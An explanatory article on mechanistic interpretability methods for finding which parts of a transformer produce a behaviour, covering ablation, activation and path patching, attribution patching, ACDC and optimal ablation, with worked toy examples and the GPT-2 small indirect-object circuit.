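# Which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour: counterfactual tests and exhaustive enumeration

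## What does it mean for part of a network to matter to a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the computations inside a trained neural network and tries to connect them to what the network does. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and there is no record of what each one is for. So when a language model completes a sentence correctly or refuses a request, its developers have to find out by experiment which of its parts produced the result.

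One way to find out which parts of a network matter to a behaviour is to change a single part, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes. Another is to try to account for every part that contributes. The first takes less work, but how much it can show depends on what the researcher means by "this part matters", which can be any of several quite different claims.

### Inside a transformer

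Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

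Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

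Because every block adds its output to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + Σ over layers (attention output + MLP output)

One last matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out a convenient consequence. A matrix applied to a sum gives a sum, so every head and every MLP has its own additive share of each logit. (A normalisation step complicates this a little, but for any one input it amounts to roughly a fixed rescaling.)

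That share covers only what a component adds directly to the final score. A head in layer 2 may add nothing useful to the score directly and still be indispensable, because a head in layer 9 depends on its output. Reading off the sum misses such a head, which is the main reason researchers intervene on networks.

### What counts as a component

A component is any part of a network that one can intervene on separately, and components can be defined at many levels of detail. Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse components. Inside an MLP, each value the nonlinear function produces is a neuron, and the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron. An edge is the connection through which one component's output becomes part of another's input. Some researchers work with learned features, which are directions in activation space found by a separately trained model. Others divide the weights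 into components.

Neurons and attention heads are already defined by the network's architecture. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that intervening on each neuron in turn is straightforward, whereas finding learned directions requires additional methods. But neurons and heads may be the wrong parts to study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. If so, correctly finding that neuron 692 matters to a behaviour may tell a researcher very little.

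### From a behaviour to a number

To tell whether changing a component changed a behaviour, we need a way to measure the behaviour. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The paper's main metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

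Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit, so the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and a difference of zero means it gives them equal probability.

The logit difference does not capture everything that affects the model's prediction. If a component raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it signals that a name should come next, the difference stays the same. The same model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, since other words were also possible. A component can therefore matter to "predicts Mary" and be irrelevant to "prefers Mary to John", which is the behaviour that Wang and colleagues measured.

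### Circuits and what lies outside them

Researchers usually expect a group of components to produce a behaviour together. They call this group and the connections between its members a circuit, and the rest of the network its complement. To test a proposed circuit, they leave it running and replace the complement's activations with values meant to carry no information about the input. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is faithful. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many researchers reserve the word "faithful" for circuits that are also necessary. An advantage of the looser definition is that it keeps necessity as a separate question.

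What a circuit excludes depends on what the researcher decided to count. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads. As they report, it makes up 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, but it includes 18% of the model's 144 heads. They also left all the MLPs running, so the complement in their experiments consisted of other attention heads.

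### Six claims in one phrase

An experimenter who reports that a component or set of components, S, matters to a behaviour might mean any of the following.

1. Existence: changing S changes the metric, on at least some input.
2. Size: changing S changes the metric by a stated amount, averaged over stated inputs.
3. Necessity: with S out of action, the behaviour fails.
4. Sufficiency: with only S in action, the behaviour survives.
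5. Exclusivity: nothing outside S contributes.
6. Uniqueness: no other set would do as well as S.

One good experiment can support the existence claim. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from an example published by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This is a sound causal experiment, and no inventory of the model's other neurons could overturn its result. It also measures the size of the effect for that riddle and that way of removing neurons. But as Yavuz observes, it does not show whether ten of the neurons would have been enough, or four, or four entirely different ones.

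Necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. Barez and colleagues score them as follows, with each metric averaged over a set of prompts:

necessity of S = 1 − (metric with S replaced ÷ metric of the untouched model)

sufficiency of S = metric with everything outside S replaced ÷ metric of the untouched model

For example, if removing a group of heads reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, the group's necessity would be 0.75. Necessity and sufficiency are measured in different runs of the network, one with S removed and the other with everything else removed, so neither score can be calculated from the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "sufficient" differently, to describe an intervention on S that is enough to shift the output. That is a much weaker finding than S producing the behaviour by itself.

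Exclusivity is harder, because it is a claim about every set of components outside S. Two results from Wang and colleagues show how it can fail unnoticed. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later MLPs together. Single knockouts alone would therefore have made the later MLPs look irrelevant. The researchers also found heads that push against the right name. If one component outside S raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though both components contribute.

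*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which describes a method for splitting a model's weights into pieces, sets a standard that would catch such cases. For a given input, removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces should leave the output unchanged. Removing them all at once tests only one combination.

Uniqueness is also a claim about all other sets, but it concerns what they could do rather than what they are doing now. A group of neurons that plays no part in the current answer might still be able to produce it. The claim must also be restricted, because the whole network always does as well as any circuit within it. The restriction can be to sets of the same size or, as Joshi and colleagues put it, to alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms.

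A single counterexample refutes a claim of exclusivity or uniqueness. The existence claim, that S has some effect, is harder to refute because its denial is a universal statement about all inputs and all circumstances in which S might have made a difference. So a null result from one experiment establishes much less than a positive one.

Researchers do not always keep their wording within these limits. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They rightly call these gaps potential, because the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Typically, researchers find *a* circuit for some behaviour but describe it as *the* circuit.

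### Significance is not importance

A statistical test checks whether a measured effect could be noise, so with enough prompts almost any real effect will pass, however small. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, then over 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.002 and the effect is five standard errors from zero. But the effect is only about 0.3% of a logit difference of 3.56. To address this, Barez and colleagues have the researcher choose in advance the smallest effect she would consider meaningful.

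Searching through many components carries the opposite risk, that some will seem to matter by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect on a behaviour, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still flag about seven. Joshi and colleagues warn that structure found in such a search may be no better than a random baseline, and they note that the same problem arises in any field that tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

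A large and solid effect can be unimportant to the question at hand. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did not reduce it, so by the usual standards the chosen neurons matter to knowing capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely moved. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, and there was no sign that they carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. The model needs that constant signal, so the existence claim is true, but the 27% drop is not evidence that the neurons store geography.

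### Three kinds of exhaustive account

If exclusivity and uniqueness are claims about all the other sets, the obvious way to test them is to be exhaustive. But "exhaustive" has three meanings in this field, and an account can be exhaustive in one sense and not in the others.

One way to measure how much each component matters is to divide the total effect among the components, so that their shares add up to the whole. The simplest example is writing a logit as the sum of the components' direct contributions. However, a component's share need not equal the amount the effect would change if one removed that component.

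One can intervene on every subset of components and record the metric each time. Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. The results are complete for each group but do not cover the thousands of neurons that Yavuz did not select. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, which is too many to test.

Alternatively, one can list all the parts of a network by splitting its activations or weights into pieces that together make up the whole. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the first step in reverse engineering a network, before working out what each piece does. A full list of parts therefore does not show which of them a given behaviour depends on.

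Testing every component once differs from testing every subset, and takes much less computation. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of every single connection in models of a visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. It then tested whether the top-ranked connections could reproduce the models' responses to moving patterns with all the other connections set to zero. Even when the ranking used the true single-connection effects, this took a median of 320 of the 604 connections, so the individual effects had not shown which connections work together.

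### A network small enough to write out

A toy example makes it possible to compare these approaches with the whole truth in view. Take a network with three components, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0), and let the behaviour metric be

M = min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C

A and B supply the same thing, and the metric caps their joint contribution at 1, so having both is no better than having either. C adds 0.5 whatever the other two are doing. With three components there are eight subsets:

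| Components switched on | M |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1.5 |
| B and C | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 |

The bottom row shows the intact network. Any score for the importance of A, B or C must be computed from these eight numbers.

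## How do ablation and patching measure a component's effect?

A, B and C in the toy network can be off, but an attention head in a transformer has no off state, because whatever vector it adds to the residual stream becomes part of the input to later layers, even if that vector is all zeros. To disable a head, a researcher has to replace its output with another vector.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zeros or the component's average output over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with the output the same component produces on another prompt, which the researcher chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching in most situations because it is more targeted. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the information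 that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component can damage the answer if the component carries any of these facts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any effect must come from components that deal with the landmark.

### One experiment, step by step

The prompts below resemble a pair that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through for the Mary-and-John task.

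1. Choose a clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a corrupted prompt that differs in one word, with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of all its components. Record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same metric. It should now be negative.
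4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute as usual.
5. Read the metric and compare it with the value from step 3.
6. Do the same for every other component of interest, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Averaging over pairs removes the model's biases towards particular words. Nanda found that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about one logit towards "John" over "Mary", roughly a third of the logit difference in his example. This bias cancels if the names are swapped in half the pairs.

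The change that a patch causes is the component's indirect effect, so called because the input affects the output by way of that component. Mueller and colleagues write it as

indirect effect of z = m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′))

Here x is the input, m is the metric, z is the component's activation and z′ is its replacement. The "do" means the researcher sets the activation to z′ instead of letting the network compute it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order but ranks components by absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect the ranking.

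An effect of 2 logits is large if the two prompts differ by 3 and small if they differ by 30. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patched run gives the same result as the corrupted run, and 1 means the patch fully restores the clean result. For example, if the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the patch recovers 3.5 of the 7-point difference, so the score is 0.5.

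Nanda points out that a patch could score 0.5 just by breaking something, because a model that had lost all information about the names would also have a logit difference of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two logits separately as well. If the patch lowered the logit for "John" without raising the one for "Mary", the component may not have supplied the right answer.

### Noising and denoising

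The experiment above is an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

The toy network has M = min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C. Let all three components be on in the clean run, where M is 1.5, and off in the corrupted run, where M is 0. Changing one component at a time gives:

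| Component | Fall in M from noising | Rise in M from denoising |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noising A doesn't change M because B still supplies the same information. Denoising A restores two thirds of the clean value because A can supply that information without B. So noising tests whether the behaviour needs a component's information when everything else is intact (necessity), and denoising tests whether that information is enough when everything else is corrupted (sufficiency). A is enough to produce the capped part of M but isn't needed for it. Noising and denoising give the same result for C because its contribution doesn't depend on the other components.

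Now suppose the behaviour needs both A and B, so that M = A × B. Noising either one takes M from 1 to 0, but denoising only one leaves M at 0 because the other is still corrupted. An experimenter who used only denoising would therefore miss both components. Heimersheim and Nanda use a similar pair of cases to argue that researchers should choose the direction deliberately. A null result in one direction is consistent with a positive result in the other.

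A successful denoising experiment also doesn't establish the sufficiency claim in the earlier list, that the behaviour survives with only S active. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. But the neuron's saved activation comes from the clean run, in which the head had already copied "Nobel". The neuron could not compute that activation from corrupted inputs.

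Denoising therefore finds what Heimersheim and Nanda call a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that together carry all the information needed for the rest of the computation. In this example, noising would also reveal the head and the two input words.

### Testing one route at a time

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads from it receives the altered output, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that head to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot show whether head A affects the output only through head B, or affects it directly while B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal.

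Path patching can, by letting only a chosen receiver see the change. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the Mary-and-John task, and for one sending head and one receiver it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an alternative prompt, saving all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the alternative prompt. Hold every other attention head's output at its original value, but let the MLPs recompute.
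3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through them, so the sender's effect reaches the receiver only along the residual stream, possibly through MLPs. When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

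Patching can also target one of an attention head's inputs. The head forms a query at the current position and compares it with keys at earlier positions to determine where to attend, then copies values from the positions it attends to. Path patching can show, for example, that one head affects another by changing the second head's query, and therefore where it attends.

### The circuit for the Mary-and-John task

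Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Their alternative prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits.

The researchers first tested each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a large increase. The first three heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head's output would be if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

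The researchers next asked why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so these heads normally suppress attention to the repeated name. The researchers then patched into the values of those four heads and found others that detect the repetition. One step further back, they found heads that attend to the previous token.

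The full circuit has seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
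| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are knocked out |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Wang and colleagues were less certain of some rows. The attention patterns of heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 were fuzzy, and the researchers say they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

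Patching can also help to show what information a component carries. The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (wherever the first "John" stood). Wang and colleagues built prompts in which one signal stayed correct while the other pointed the wrong way or was random, then patched the four heads' outputs from those prompts. The resulting logit difference was close to

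2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if random. The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Both signals matter, then, but position matters more than twice as much. No ablation with zeros could have separated them, because it would have removed both.

Simple patching, without this tracing, found only part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time over 500 prompts, swapping a name to make each corrupted prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head they detected in the main groups belonged to the published circuit, so the problem was missed heads. They concluded that finding the whole circuit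 had required both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### Estimating every effect at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each component and each pair of prompts. This is manageable for 144 heads, but Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each position.

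Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let f(a) be the metric when a component's activation is a and the rest of the network recomputes around it. Patching measures f(replacement) − f(original) exactly. If f is close to a straight line between those two points, its slope at the original activation is enough:

estimated effect = (replacement − original) · gradient of the metric at the original

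The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying each number's change by its rate and adding up the results.

The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the original and replacement activations, so three passes are enough for all components. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes and estimates on that basis that attribution patching would be 30,000 times faster for testing every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

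The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the path. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. If one key changes, the attention it receives follows an S-shaped curve, σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the key's score relative to the other keys. The curve is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves s from 6 to −2. Attention falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −8 predicts a drop of 0.02, which misses 98% of the effect.

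Estimates can also go wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true total effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it becomes −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues propose a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time to break up the cancelling routes, then average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

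A more general remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the original and the replacement. This idea comes from integrated gradients, a method for crediting a prediction to parts of its input. In the attention example, the slopes at s = 5, 3, 1 and −1 average about 0.111. Multiplying by −8 gives a drop of 0.89, very close to the true 0.88. However, following each component along its own path again requires separate runs for each component. Moving the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other gives gradients for all components at every step, but the averages then no longer match the effect of patching one component alone.

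Nanda found the plain estimate decent for the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes too much at once for a linear approximation to be accurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and true effects for connections in a small model that completes Python documentation.

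Mueller and colleagues call such estimates "technically not causal", since nobody has intervened on the component. It makes sense to use them to choose which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and then actually patch the highest-ranked ones, which removes components that the estimate wrongly flagged. This method misses a component with a large effect and an estimate near zero, because nobody patches it, so they concentrated on fixing that kind of error.

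### From single effects to a circuit

A list of effects is not yet a circuit. Researchers still have to search for the components and connections worth keeping.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which heads and MLPs are nodes and connections are edges. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, it does the following for each edge:

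1. Replace the activation passing along the edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. Edges already removed stay corrupted.
2. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
3. If the increase is below a threshold chosen in advance, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

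The search is greedy, meaning it makes one decision at a time and never goes back. Conmy and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

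The toy network shows why the order of removal can matter. Suppose the same procedure is applied to A, B and C, using the change in M instead of the KL divergence and a threshold of 0.1. Removing A first doesn't change M, so A is removed for good. Removing B then lowers M from 1.5 to 0.5, so B is kept. C is also kept, which makes the result B and C. Starting with B would have given A and C. Both results reproduce the full value of M, and you can't tell from either run that the other result exists.

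ACDC also needs at least one forward pass per edge. Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate to every edge, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. On three tasks it recovered previously published circuits about as well as ACDC or better, using a small fraction of the compute. The method cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as the logit difference.

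The more important difference is that edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others intact. In the toy network, a small change to A or B in the clean run leaves M at 1.5, so both score zero and only C looks important. A circuit made of C alone gives M = 0.5. Syed and colleagues suggest running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved results on their Python task. This would not help in the toy network, because edge attribution patching would already have removed A and B, and ACDC can only remove parts.

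### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, and researchers still use them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, covers path patching, attribution patching and edge attribution patching. It also covers a later version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients to find more faithful circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses ACDC as its example of automated circuit discovery.

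Patching is also used on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying these models. Their data come in pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, which can serve as the clean and corrupted inputs. The library uses noising by default and also offers denoising and zero ablation. Its normalised score runs in the opposite direction to Zhang and Nanda's, so 1 means that a patch has completely removed the model's preference.

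The Mary-and-John task is also still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to look for learned features in GPT-2 small that distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones, partly because the findings can be compared with an already published circuit.

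## How much does the answer depend on the analyst's choices?

To compute an indirect effect, m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′)), the researcher has to choose the replacement value z′, the prompts x and the metric m. Changing any of these can change the score, and sometimes whether a component seems to matter at all.

Whether an attention head appears to matter can depend on how the analyst changes its input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. On prompts containing a number followed by a hyphen, the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when the researchers added noise to the input of head 5.6, but was 88.0% when they gave the head input from a prompt with a different number. When they did the same to all the heads together, the figures were 26.9% with noise and 88.1% with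 a different number. The researchers suspect that head 5.6 helps the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt in the set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is in English, for example, the replacement activation can still carry the information that the text is English.

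The methods also differ in whether they give the network activations it never normally has. Suppose two neurons take the values 3 + cos θ and 3 + sin θ, where the angle θ depends on the input and is spread evenly over all directions. Plotted together, their values lie on a circle of radius 1 around (3, 3). Mean ablation sets them to (3, 3). Each neuron has the value 3 on some inputs, but they never both have it at once. Zero ablation sets them to (0, 0), which is even further from the circle.

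A resampled pair lies on the circle if both values come from the same prompt. If one prompt gives (4, 3) and another gives (3, 4), taking one neuron's value from each can produce (4, 4), which is off the circle again.

*Causal scrubbing*, by researchers at Redwood Research, uses a similar two-dimensional picture to argue for resampling. If an ablation moves the activations to a point that no input produces, training has not constrained what later layers do there, so the ablated model may do better or worse by accident.

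The error each replacement causes depends on what later layers compute from the pair. The table gives the average squared error for two possible computations. Its last column uses the constant that minimizes this error.

| What a later layer computes | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the circle | 10.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the first neuron | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

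The pair's distance from the centre of the circle is 1 on every input, so a layer that computes this distance gets no information about the input from these neurons. Zero and mean ablation still produce an error, because they move the pair off the circle. But when the layer uses the first neuron's value, resampling causes twice as much error as mean ablation, because it substitutes a wrong value rather than a neutral one.

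*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies how later layers compensate for ablated ones, notes that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations. The two methods give the same result if the metric is a linear function of the activation, but it usually isn't.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, so zero is not always the harshest replacement. Researchers still use zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it to measure necessity, then repeats the main experiments with means as a check.

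### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should count only deletion.

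Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that minimises the expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x with the component set to a), M(x) ) ]

M is the model, E is the average over prompts x, and L is a loss that compares the ablated model's output with the full model's output. a* is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular prompt.

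No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't do better. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the minimum comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information.

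There is no formula for the optimal replacement value a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. If their account is right, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods came from the replacement value.

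Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing completely, because every available constant might mislead the model a little. The best constant also depends on the prompts and the loss. Because a constant can replace the part of a component's contribution that is the same on every prompt, optimal ablation is unsuitable for measuring that part.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual control

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows how a fixed contribution can mislead. Each of the ten questions had two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the margin was the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. Yavuz searched two layers for neurons whose removal would lower the margin and selected 12.

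The group had a larger effect than random neurons and also passed two other checks. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%, close to the original 27%. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter.

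The difference comes from the size of the neurons' activations. Their median magnitude was 2.53, but on a given question they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. If the margin changes roughly linearly with a neuron's activation, borrowing a value has about 1/21 the effect of zeroing, so a 27% drop would shrink to about 1%.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes more generally that the effects of patching and of ablations made in the weights depend on different quantities, and that neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

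The random-neuron control didn't detect this because it varied which neurons were replaced but not the replacement value. It ruled out the possibility that zeroing any 12 neurons would have the same effect. But Yavuz had selected the neurons for their response to zeroing, partly with an estimate that multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient. A neuron with a large activation can score highly even if that activation never varies, so it's unsurprising that zeroing the selected neurons had a larger effect than zeroing random ones.

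To test whether the neurons carry anything specific to a question, the analyst has to keep the same neurons and replace their values with ones from other questions. Yavuz calls this a content-matched control and recommends reporting it alongside the random control. It can give a positive result, as in Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, where values from other questions disrupted the answers.

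Despite the negative result, the neurons might still signal "the question is about a capital" or "answer with a letter". All the prompts asked about capitals in the same format, so swapping values between them would leave either signal in place. Yavuz also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment does not test what the neurons do at earlier positions.

### Prompts and metrics

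Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts limits what it can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that establish that the answer should be a country, because they are equally necessary for both prompts.

Some early studies made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with other words. Replacing a name gives a new prompt with its own correct answer, which can serve as the wrong answer in the logit difference. Adding noise gives no such answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the replaced prompt. The noise also has to be the right strength. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing Zhang and Nanda, report that with slightly less noise than the original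 method used, a model could still recover the correct completion.

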